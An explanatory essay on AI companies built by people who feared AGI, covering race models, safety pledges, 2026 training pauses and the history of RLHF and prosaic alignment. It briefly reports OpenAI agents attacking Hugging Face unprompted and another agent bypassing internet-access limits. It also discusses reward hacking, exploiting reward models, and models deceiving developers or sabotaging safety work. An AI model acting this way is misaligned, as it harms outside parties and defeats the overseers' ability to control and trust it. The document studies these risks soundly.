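The newsletter also noted that heads of the largest technology companies had dismissed fears of extinction, which they would have had reason to spread if such fears sold AI. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook called them "more hysterical" than valid in 2016, Jeff Bezos of Amazon called them overhyped, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most AI chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven. When Zuckerberg first met Musk in 2014, he reportedly tried to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because he did not want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm. This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, but weaker evidence about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were young companies and had to persuade investors and recruits that they were working on something extraordinary.

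Altman and Amodei also warned less strongly at some times than at others. Just before the board briefly removed him in November 2023, Altman said he did not think everyone would go extinct and that the world was heading towards its best version yet. Amodei published a long, hopeful essay in October 2024, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer". The newsletter attributes the change mainly to investors, lawyers and the threat of regulation, but allows that they may really have changed their minds. On that account, their commercial interests pushed them to play down the danger, the opposite of what the marketing theory predicts for those years.

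The OpenAI emails show that fear of AI was useful to the company from its first day, mainly in hiring. The standard early offer was a salary of $175,000, while Facebook had verbally offered one founding researcher about $1.25 million a year. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make his staff large counteroffers. He planned to raise everyone's pay, and he told Musk that the team was saying DeepMind did not have "do the right thing" on its side. OpenAI could not match Google's salaries, so it gained a great deal financially if recruits believed that AGI could end the world and that OpenAI would handle it better than Google. The founders could still have held that belief sincerely.

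Some critics barely dispute the founders' sincerity. An essay in Prospect argues that Silicon Valley has promoted a myth of geniuses whose machines are beyond ordinary understanding, so successfully that its leaders now seem to believe it themselves. In the same essay, the linguist Emily Bender objects that journalists treat people in the industry as the only experts, and Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, fears that rules written for "a future fantasy" will miss where power lies today. These objections concern how much attention and authority the founders get now, so evidence that Legg was worried in 2008 doesn't answer them.

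Burry's charge is also about the present, but it is hard to test. Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because its work on safety made this an "ill-advised moment". Burry saw the delay as another way to make the technology look powerful. If OpenAI had sold shares, a critic could have said that the warnings were meant to raise the price. Since the theory can explain either decision, neither is evidence for it. Concrete proposals are easier to judge. Alvaro Bedoya, a former member of the Federal Trade Commission, has argued that large AI companies should not be able to use antitrust law to coordinate in ways that keep cheaper competitors out. Anyone can check a proposed agreement for that effect without knowing what the companies believe.

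The founders voiced their fear of AI before they had products to sell, so they did not invent the danger as marketing. But a founder may no longer believe in 2026 what he wrote in 2015, or may not tell every audience what he believes. Yudkowsky and Soares, who reject the marketing theory, point out that when Altman testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as possible concerns but left out the threat to human existence.

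## The arguments for building a technology one fears, and how they have held up

Founders and early employees of the AI companies who feared AGI have mostly given five reasons for helping to build it: AGI is coming anyway, a careful builder is better than a careless one, safety research needs the most capable models, leading companies can set norms and influence the law, and fast progress now prevents a more sudden jump later. People usually hold several of these at once, which makes their position hard to test, because when one argument looks weak they can rely on another.

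### The five arguments

Altman's case for OpenAI in 2015 began with the claim that nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. Amodei held much the same view eleven years later, when he called humanity's coming rite of passage "both turbulent and inevitable" in an essay quoted by Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). The claim has a practical basis. Computing gets cheaper, researchers publish their ideas, and whoever builds AGI first may gain enormous wealth and power, so groups in several countries have reasons to try. A worried person who stays out removes only one builder among many and gives up any influence over the rest.

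The journalist Karen Hao argues in her book *Empire of AI* that the race grew out of one company's billionaire backing, unusual ideology and gift for fundraising. Ngo disagrees in *What just happened?*, because ever cheaper computing would have let somebody else build large language models. Cheaper computing does make it likely that somebody would have built them, but it doesn't settle when, or how many companies would have raced to do it. A few years matter a great deal to anyone who thinks alignment needs more time.

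In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei makes the fullest case for having careful developers build AI. He argues that the risk of disaster depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing inside, and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, as in a roll of "grim cosmic dice." In his view, a company that takes these precautions well makes its own models safer, and those models can help defend everyone else against AI that others build carelessly.

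The strength of this argument depends on how much care a builder can take. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. He added that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. If nobody knows how to build a safe superintelligence, the most useful thing a careful company can do differently is stop before it builds an unsafe one. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

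One argument was that alignment researchers needed capable AI to experiment on, which MIRI did not have in 2005. In 2019 Amodei told Hao that OpenAI wanted a language model strong enough for "a meaningful conversation about human values and preferences". In 2021 Anthropic's staff wrote in the company's first research paper that the field had once had an excuse for not tackling alignment directly, because there was no highly capable general AI to study, but that this excuse no longer held now that large language models existed. Ngo points out that Anthropic had to build the assistant before it could study how to align it.

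In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei uses the same reasoning to explain why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. He writes that the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He has a point, since researchers can hardly study deception in a system too weak to deceive. But a more capable model would always teach researchers more than the present one, so anyone who relies on this argument needs to say separately when the lessons are no longer worth the danger.

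Amodei calls his argument about norms the "Race to the Top". When a recruit accepts a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few recruits do this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure, rivals can adopt published safety techniques, and lawmakers can learn from a company's public reports on risk. He admits that the method works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

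### Using up the overhang

The last argument is that it is safer to use each improvement as it comes than to build up an overhang, or unused potential that could make later progress sudden. Suppose companies stopped training larger models for five years while chips kept improving. When training resumed, a company could jump several generations at once, and nobody would have had practice with the models in between.

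Christiano applied the idea to money as well as chips. He wrote that low investment in AI agents built on language models creates "dry tinder", because investment will rise quickly once people see the rewards. He also thought it would be much better if the first transformative AI cost $10 billion to train rather than $1 billion, because a very large budget is harder to multiply suddenly. Altman said that faster progress on algorithms would help relieve an overhang of computing power.

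This argument has held up worst of the five. Ngo's basic objection is that earlier progress usually lets people do more later, particularly if AI helps with AI research and the gains compound. He also noticed that each safety-minded person tended to defend speeding up one ingredient, such as algorithms or investment, and to assume that another would limit the overall pace. Together they found reasons to speed up nearly every ingredient, which left little to hold progress back.

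Hardware was the constraint most likely to slow AI progress, because chip factories take years to build. But Altman later planned to raise enormous sums for new ones. Ngo, who was then working at OpenAI, had heard Altman make the overhang argument in person, and he did not conclude that Altman had been lying about his motives until he learned of these plans. Ngo also cites an estimate that five technology companies now spend more on capital projects than the world invests in producing oil and gas. Many safety researchers, including Christiano, now take seriously the possibility that AI could improve very rapidly through better software alone. If that happens, the chips that companies hurried to install would make the jump in capability larger.

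The researcher who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team disagrees with Ngo about a great deal, but agreed in a long reply to him that the overhang arguments look "bad or half-baked in retrospect". Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks too hard for them to check. Slower progress before 2022 might still have led to a worse scramble afterwards. Ngo calls the argument unfalsifiable because nobody can rerun those years to find out.

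### When would entering the race lower the risk?

The other arguments can be right in general and still be bad advice for a particular company. In an invented example, the chance of an AI catastrophe is 20 per cent if a careful new company stays out, 10 per cent if it enters and leads the field, and 25 per cent if it enters and does not lead, because it has then mostly added one more competitor.

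If *p* is the company's chance of leading, the risk after it enters is 10*p* + 25(1 − *p*) per cent, or 25 − 15*p*. This is less than 20 only if *p* is greater than one third. An even chance of leading would bring the risk down to 17.5 per cent, while a one-in-five chance would push it up to 22 per cent.

The threshold moves a long way when the other guesses change, as these invented cases show:

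| Case | Risk if it stays out | Risk if it enters and leads | Risk if it enters and does not lead | Chance of leading it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 20% | 10% | 25% | 33% |
| Its care helps less | 20% | 15% | 25% | 50% |
| One more competitor does little harm | 20% | 10% | 21% | 9% |
| The existing companies are already fairly careful | 12% | 10% | 25% | 87% |

A founder has to guess all of these figures while wanting a particular answer. A low opinion of rivals, fair or not, makes starting a company look better because it raises the estimated risk of staying out. OpenAI's founders thought poorly of DeepMind, and Amodei's group left OpenAI with a similar opinion of its leaders.

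Also, only one company can lead at a time. If four equally good groups are thinking of entering, each has a one-in-four chance of leading, and on the original numbers none of them should enter. But if each believes it is a little better than the others and rates its chance at 40 per cent, all four go ahead. Their estimates add up to 160 per cent, so they cannot all be right, but no founder can see the error from his own estimate alone.

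Amodei would dispute the column for a company that enters and does not lead. He says the Race to the Top still works when a company is behind, though less powerfully. If entering lowers the risk even for a company in third place, then a company doesn't need a minimum chance of leading to justify entering. Much of the disagreement about Anthropic is therefore about whether a careful company that isn't winning makes its rivals behave better or mainly makes them hurry.

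### Why more teams can mean less safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, all from the circle around the early institutes, presented a mathematical model of several teams racing to build the first AGI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), two years before OpenAI began. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI does not cause a catastrophe, so a winning team that chose 0.2 has an 80 per cent chance of causing one.

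Suppose one team has a capability of 0.7 and another has 0.5, both know this, and each would find a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. The weaker team then has nothing to lose by dropping all its precautions, which gives it a score of 0.5. The stronger team can match that score with a safety level of at most 0.2, since 0.7 minus 0.2 is 0.5, and we can assume it wins a tie.

Now a third team enters with a capability of 0.65. It can also drop its precautions, so the leader has to cut its safety to 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises from 80 to 95 per cent. Extra teams tend to reduce safety in this way, even if they don't win, because the leader is likely to have a closer rival. If capabilities are random within some range, the average gap between the best two teams is a third of that range with two teams, but a sixth with five.

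A newcomer can reduce the danger in this model if it is far enough ahead. With a capability of 0.95, it would lead the old front-runner by 0.25 and could choose slightly more safety than the old front-runner did. But if it insisted on full safety, its score would fall below zero and it would lose, leaving the others as dangerous as before. Less hostility between teams would also help. If each team thought a rival's safe victory half as good as its own, the original leader could choose a safety level of 0.4, because the weaker team would have less reason to take risks. Armstrong and his colleagues also found, to their surprise, that the danger grows as teams learn more about one another's capabilities.

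The model is highly simplified, with a single winner and a single moment of danger. If skill matters far more than risk-taking, the leader can usually be careful and still win. The model also treats safety only as a loss of speed. Amodei would reply that care attracts good staff and customers, so a careful company may gain some speed. That is plausible for precautions that also improve the product, but much less so for a decision not to train an AI model at all.

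### The most optimistic group decides

A race can also start because one group misjudges whether to enter. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). Suppose that entering is a bad idea, and that five groups consider it independently, each with a 20 per cent chance of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, so there is about a 67 per cent chance that at least one group enters. With ten groups, that chance rises to about 89 per cent.

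The group that acts is the one with the most optimistic estimate, so a founder should suspect his own enthusiasm if other informed people have declined the same opportunity. Bostrom and his colleagues suggest giving weight to what the others think. If the five groups voted and followed the majority, the chance of entering when they should not would drop to about 6 per cent.

The arithmetic assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently, which is doubtful for people who read the same blogs and went to the same conferences. If they all shared one mistaken belief, the chance that any group entered would be only 20 per cent, but then all five would enter together, and a vote wouldn't help. The curse also applies only if entry is a mistake. Still, it fits the founding of OpenAI fairly well, since Yudkowsky and Soares, by their own account, objected beforehand but had no power to stop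 it.

### What the companies promised

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. In the terms of the race model, OpenAI was promising to treat a responsible rival's victory as a good result, and this would have eased the race considerably.

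But OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was, and it left the details to later agreements. In September 2026 Altman publicly agreed with Amodei that companies should pace AI development, and in November Amodei wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities in one field after another. The two companies were still competing at the end of the year. Outsiders cannot say that OpenAI broke its promise, because OpenAI never defined the condition in a way they could check.

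Anthropic made a more concrete promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, which ties stronger safeguards to specific levels of capability. The company pledged to pause development if the safeguards were not ready, but dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

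A reasonable argument for the change is that if Anthropic stopped while level with its rivals, they might carry on and Anthropic would lose its influence over them. But that argument applied equally in 2023, when the company made the pledge. A promise to pause also matters most in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest, and the new policy excuses Anthropic from pausing unless it is comfortably ahead.

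Ngo mentions an earlier change that is harder to document. He writes that Amodei had intended Anthropic not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, but had not discussed this in public. When the company later began to advance the frontier, outsiders could not hold him to that intention. Ngo credits Anthropic, though, with not releasing its assistant, Claude, before ChatGPT came out.

### The pauses of 2026

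In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run of that kind until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026). On 20 September another agent bypassed limits on its internet access. OpenAI then paused all other work in which its most capable models used tools, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved a model planned for release in October. Anthropic had meanwhile suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

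These pauses are evidence for the argument for a careful builder, since both companies chose to stop profitable work when no law required it. But OpenAI acted after its agents had attacked another company, and the early advocates worried mainly about an accident that would allow no second attempt. Most of the pauses that the companies ended lasted only weeks.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with access like an employee's, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and that governments try to coordinate with China. Anthropic immediately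 committed to letting such evaluators in.

Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Musk also endorsed the essay. He thought research itself was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Governments were less welcoming. The newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Trump answered "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI. The Chinese suspicion had some basis, since Amodei also wanted to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China so that it could not overtake the United States during a slowdown, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

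In late November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and that no accident had prompted the delay. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving capabilities to safety and related work, was moving more than a hundred other employees, and had fixed over 18,000 weaknesses in its own systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Smaller research projects continued. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones, and might lengthen the wait later.

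*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical response on the software engineer's blog Tech Trenches, notes that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original training date or can check the new one. The prospectus for Anthropic's share sale had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks. The company also released new models ten days before its shares began trading on 19 November. Amodei wants a law to make every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next, but Anthropic waits 14 days and decides for itself which work is exempt as safety research.

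The same writer accepts that something probably did move, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also mentions a larger sacrifice that Amodei described, in which Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June and probably lost much of a several-month lead. If Amodei's account is right, the company has sometimes given up a large advantage for the sake of caution. But a voluntary delay by one company is a weak remedy for a race among many, and Amodei says that only a law can ensure that everyone complies.

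Amodei's argument about norms has a mixed record so far. OpenAI quickly copied Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators, and Amodei points out that a White House accord with leading companies later that month recommended similar steps. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, welcomed the promise but reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither company has given evaluators full employee access, because both have trade secrets to protect. He also thinks that Anthropic's example encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as to compete on responsibility, and that even its best practices fall far short of what is needed.

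A few hours after Amodei's second essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published a proposal for flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Leaders of both companies were now discussing limits in public, but Amodei still described a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. Mowshowitz would like him to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant country, since his answer would show how much of his objection is about China.

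### Did the community advance what it meant to restrain?

The alignment community had planned to make alignment advance faster than capabilities. Ngo argues that its members instead became a major force behind capabilities at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, partly through RLHF, which helped make ChatGPT a useful product. He does not claim to know that this made the world worse, because he does not trust anyone, including himself, to calculate such things. But he thinks people who keep producing the opposite of what they set out to do, a tendency he calls "pessimization", should not be trusted with great power, and neither should a community that fails to hold them accountable.

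Ngo blames the habit of justifying a job by its small expected effect on a huge outcome. There are so many possible futures that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the job they want would help. He compares this to investors who recognise a stock-market bubble but plan to sell just before it bursts, and who make the bubble bigger by staying in. He includes himself in the criticism and says that money, prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He once downvoted a post criticising the community's silence about AI companies because he feared alienating OpenAI.

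Some of his readers gave a simpler explanation. Capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment, especially while models were weak, and anyone who convinced the world that AGI mattered was bound to inspire some people to build it. If so, the poor ratio of safety to capability is weak evidence about anybody's judgement, since perhaps no available plan would have done much better. This objection is serious, but the difficulty was foreseeable, and it is also a reason to be wary of plans that depend on advancing capabilities and alignment together. MIRI saw the danger clearly enough to keep most of its research private from 2018.

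Others replied that someone else would have done the same work. One commenter argued that even a laboratory that refused to race commercially would have to match the most capable models to have any effect on safety. A critic of this reasoning called it "a kind of accounting fraud", because people claim credit for the good effects of their work and dismiss the bad ones as inevitable. Ngo adds that, in the case of ChatGPT, the main "someone else" was another group of safety-minded researchers, who were telling themselves the same thing. If each group goes ahead because it expects the other to, each can correctly say that the work would have happened without it, but the work would not have happened if both had held back.

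The argument that it is worth having a worried company at the frontier depends on what such a company has done with its position. The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team accepts that many alignment projects made AI more valuable and so attracted investment, but thinks this was unavoidable, because a model that ignores its user's wishes is also a bad product. The same researcher says things could be worse. Today's systems do far less damage than they could, and many write out their reasoning in ordinary language that people can monitor. They can also help with vague tasks such as investigating a failure, which matters if people hope to use AI to make later AI safe.

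Ngo grants that many things have gone better than people expected, but he puts most of this down to luck. He compares the situation to one in which people in 1905 foresee the First World War and try to prevent it, and their leaders then take jobs designing more accurate weapons in the hope of sparing civilians. The weapons do become more accurate, but this also brings in orders for more of them. The Anthropic researcher accepted that such a role could be worthwhile for someone who knew its downsides. Neither thinks the comparison settles how much good the more accurate weapons would do.

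### Evidence that could separate these views

Historians could partly answer how soon other people would have built the same systems. They could look at how long companies with few safety-minded researchers took to reach each advance independently, and whether those companies were already planning to pursue it. Ngo recalls that DeepMind paid little attention to OpenAI's early language models until a safety researcher arrived from OpenAI and argued for building larger ones. His account counts against the idea that everyone was about to build such models, but he is only one witness. Internal budgets and research plans from 2018 to 2021 would be better evidence.

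The benefits of having a worried company at the frontier should be visible in its rivals' behavior. A rival adopting an easy practice to attract recruits is only weak evidence for the Race to the Top. The evidence would be much stronger if a rival delayed a profitable model because Anthropic had delayed one, or kept a burdensome safeguard after the publicity had faded. Laws would also be evidence if records showed that a company's lobbying had made them stricter.

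Judging the early advocates by their visible achievements gives too much weight to those who built something, because it misses those who decided not to. In early 2023, for example, Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague, discussed several ideas for making language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their thoughts, but chose not to publish or pursue them. One of its members later wrote that the group earned almost no credit for this and had trouble keeping staff and finding money.

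Ngo suggests that people state in advance which beliefs their decisions depend on, and then say publicly when one turns out to be false. Amodei's promise to stop if AI could not be built safely would be much easier to test if he named the results that would change his mind. The Anthropic researcher has partly done this by stating what the plan requires of each generation of AI. It must not take over or sabotage safety work, and it must be capable enough to help people make the next generation safe. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably measure how close a system is to taking over, so the plan could appear to be working until it failed.

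## How alignment researchers came to work inside the companies

Many people who feared AI took jobs as alignment researchers at other people's companies instead of doing theory at MIRI or founding their own. Such a job would have made little sense to the early theorists, because they did not expect anyone to make an ordinary machine-learning system safe after building it. Somebody first had to argue that researchers could usefully work on such systems. Paul Christiano made that argument most fully, and then took one of the first such jobs himself.

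### The case for prosaic alignment

Christiano had been active on LessWrong since 2010 and had co-written several papers in agent foundations. In 2017 he finished a doctorate in learning theory, the mathematics of what machines can learn from data, according to a podcast interview by Filan (2021). By then he was urging researchers to study "prosaic" AGI, AGI that people would build with methods like today's, without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence.

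He thought AGI might arrive this way. If it did, he thought nobody would know how to align it, and building it might not teach people anything that made alignment easier. So he considered this a natural case to work on first, and researchers could start immediately because they already had the methods. He called this work prosaic AI alignment.

His position conflicted with several of the beliefs that had made theory look like the best career:

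| Question | MIRI's theorists | Christiano |
|---|---|---|
| How will people build AGI? | Nobody knows, so study ideal reasoners | Perhaps with today's methods, so study those |
| How fast will it overtake people? | Perhaps too suddenly for anyone to respond | Gradually, as AI speeds up its own development by degrees |
| Can people align a system without a much deeper understanding of intelligence? | Probably not | Possibly, and research can find out |
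| What counts as success? | A guarantee that nobody ever creates an unaligned superintelligence | Leaving the next generation of intelligences at least as well placed as people were when they built it |

The view that progress will be gradual supports much of the rest, because researchers could then test a method on this year's system and fix it before next year's.

AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* lists further reasons for his relative optimism. He thought it unlikely in advance that any one problem would reduce the expected value of the future by as much as 10 per cent. He also expected several "saving throws": if one thing went badly, something else might still prevent a catastrophe. He observed that many algorithmic problems turn out to be either solvable within a century or provably impossible, so he thought AI safety was reasonably likely to be easy. That last inference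 is weak, because a solution that takes eighty years to find would come too late if AGI arrives in twenty.

The two camps were closer in 2016 than they later seemed. Taylor (2016) and her colleagues at MIRI explored eight research areas for aligning advanced machine-learning systems, and cited Christiano. They insisted that a solution must still work on systems much more capable than those of the day, so it could not depend on the system never discovering a certain fact or thinking of a certain strategy.

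Christiano also set a demanding standard when he had money to give to researchers. He asked for "differential progress", which he defined in *AI alignment topics* as work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. Critics have since judged his own best-known research by a similar standard.

### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

Christiano's blog posts persuaded people who already worried about superintelligence. Most machine-learning researchers did not share that worry, and they needed a version of the problem they could work on without changing their view of the future. In June 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave them one. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain and one at OpenAI. The other two, Christiano and Steinhardt, were at universities.

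They wrote about accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real AI systems. Steinhardt had suggested much the same pitch after the 2013 debate with Yudkowsky. The paper sets out five problems, and a cleaning robot illustrates each of them:

1. **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route across the room.
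2. **Reward hacking.** Its makers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
3. **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but nobody has time to check every object it picks up.
4. **Safe exploration.** It may try out new ways of mopping, but it should never try a wet mop in an electrical socket.
5. **Changed conditions.** It learned to clean offices, and its habits are dangerous in a factory.

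A doctoral student could take any of these as a thesis topic, run experiments and publish at an ordinary conference. The supervisor did not have to believe in extinction risk, and a company could hire the student afterwards because it wanted reliable products. But the work was less closely connected to the original fear, since a researcher who stops a robot from breaking vases may have learned very little about a machine that can outwit its owner.

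"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" was written by researchers who also helped to form the new profession. Schulman was already at OpenAI, where Amodei and Christiano joined him to work on safety. Olah later co-founded Anthropic.

### How RLHF works

The most influential work of OpenAI's safety team was on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It is one answer to the old difficulty of specifying a goal. Nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can look at two answers and say which is better. The method uses such comparisons in three steps:

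1. **People compare answers.** The AI model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks which is better.
2. **A second model learns the preferences.** This "reward model" gives every answer a score. Engineers adjust it until the scores predict people's choices.
3. **The first model trains towards high scores.** It produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

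In the usual version of the second step, if answers A and B have scores *a* and *b*, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(*b* − *a*)). Equal scores give 50 per cent, a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent, and a three-point lead gives about 95 per cent. If people keep choosing B when A is three points ahead, the prediction is badly wrong, so training changes both scores a lot.

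The reward model only approximates human judgement, however. Training the first model against it for too long produces answers that score highly because of the reward model's mistakes. Engineers therefore usually subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the first model's answers drift from those it gave before this training.

In 2017 Christiano, Leike, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used the method to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons. A later OpenAI paper applied it to summarising text and measured how the summaries got worse when training pushed the score too far. A reader of *What just happened?*, Ngo's history of these events, pointed out that Yudkowsky had praised the later paper because the researchers imagined in advance how their method would break and then measured it. He called this unprecedented at the time.

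RLHF is also limited because people can reward only what they can judge, and measuring does not remove this limit. A convincing wrong answer may score better than an awkward right one, and the problem gets worse as tasks get harder.

Around 2018, alignment researchers had three proposals for supervising AI on tasks too hard for people to check unaided. In Christiano's iterated amplification, a person answers a hard question by dividing it among several AI assistants, a new AI learns to imitate the team, and the process repeats with the new AI as the assistant. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving proposed with colleagues at OpenAI, two AIs argue opposite sides and a person judges. Jan Leike, then at DeepMind, proposed recursive reward modelling, in which people use AIs they have already trained to help evaluate the next one.

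All three treated RLHF as a first step, but Ngo writes that, roughly speaking, the next step never came. He knows of only two attempts at a more principled approach inside OpenAI, and neither got very far. He also agrees with Yudkowsky that iterated amplification hides the hard part of the problem in how the assistants interact. In his view, the team's engineering was hard to distinguish from what a far-sighted person trying to maximise capabilities would have done.

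Sam Marks, the head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, thinks researchers were right to work on RLHF before debate. If debate seemed to produce better answers, they could tell whether the arguing had helped, or whether the human ratings alone explained the improvement, only by comparing debate with plain RLHF. They therefore had to understand RLHF first. This is a good reason to begin with RLHF, but it doesn't explain why so little followed.

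### From GPT-2 to ChatGPT

A model has to be able to converse before it can learn from human feedback in conversation. OpenAI's early language models, which learned to predict the next word in a text, conversed badly. Irving told the journalist Sebastian Mallaby that the team struggled for a while to get these models to follow instructions, and then decided to make them stronger.

Amodei led that effort. In *What just happened?*, Ngo describes an unpublished document from about 2018 in which Amodei argued that progress depended mostly on a "big blob of compute". He pushed OpenAI to build GPT-2 and then the much larger GPT-3, which it trained on 10,000 specialised processors. He justified this largely by saying it would help alignment research, though Ngo understands that he also wanted to increase OpenAI's lead over China.

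Not everyone on the safety team agreed. Mallaby names Christiano among those who favoured this aggressive scaling, but Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported the scaling of GPT-2. Outsiders could not have known this. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from his years there, only an endorsement of its safety team. He thinks people took Christiano's good reputation as a reason to trust the company's whole strategy. Ngo adds that he and most of OpenAI's other alignment researchers did no better.

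Ngo had also criticised Amodei for publishing research on "scaling laws". The research showed that language models improve predictably with more computing power, and it helped convince academics that AGI was plausible. Ngo withdrew part of this criticism after readers produced evidence that OpenAI had held the paper back for about six months and that Amodei may have opposed its release.

Two later projects led to ChatGPT. In InstructGPT, published in early 2022, OpenAI's alignment team used RLHF, which trains a model on people's preferences, to make GPT-3 follow instructions. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

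The other project was WebGPT, which let a model look things up on the internet. Schulman was working on it by 2021. Ngo remembers him presenting it as alignment work, arguing roughly that a model that can check facts will be more honest. That argument was enough to attract several researchers who cared about alignment, including Jacob Hilton, Jeff Wu and William Saunders. Another member of OpenAI's reinforcement-learning team recalls telling everyone involved that this was obviously not a good theory of how the work would help.

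ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. One researcher on the team described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web", because it kept the question-and-answer format and the RLHF but dropped the unreliable browsing. Ngo does not clearly remember how the team justified the launch on safety grounds, or whether it did.

### DeepMind and Anthropic

DeepMind reached a similar product by a different route. When Ngo arrived in 2018, few people there took AGI seriously outside the technical safety team and a secretive AGI group that some staff called the "danger team". Both teams had trouble recruiting. The AGI group trained agents to act in simulated worlds because those who took AGI seriously believed an AI would need some kind of body to become generally intelligent.

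A former member of the company's communications and policy staff, replying to Ngo, recalled that it also advised researchers to dismiss questions about existential risk as science-fiction alarmism and change the subject to health or climate. Relaxing this guidance took months of internal lobbying, against resistance from middle managers rather than the company's leaders. The arrival of Irving and other well-regarded safety researchers helped. For someone in 2018 who wanted a company to take the risk seriously, their effect was a fair argument for working inside one.

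Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019. Hassabis thought language was of limited value to a system with no experience of the physical world, but Irving argued that human writing already contains what people have learned from the world. According to the passage of Mallaby's book that Ngo quotes, Irving knew that OpenAI had unreleased models more than ten times larger than GPT-2, and although he could not tell his new colleagues this, he urged them to catch up.

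In 2020 he and Jack Rae began work on Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model. He then led the development of Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF, which DeepMind presented as research on alignment. Sparrow later proved important to Gemini, Google's main AI product. Hassabis had expected RLHF to fail because it seemed too easy. He later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

Anthropic's first paper, in 2021, described an assistant meant to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a second, in 2022, reported training one with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The company then replaced much of the human feedback with feedback from another AI that followed a written list of principles. This "constitutional" method needs fewer human raters and makes the intended values easier to read. But Ngo worries that Anthropic now relies on AI help so widely that it could not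 reliably tell if its models were deceiving it.

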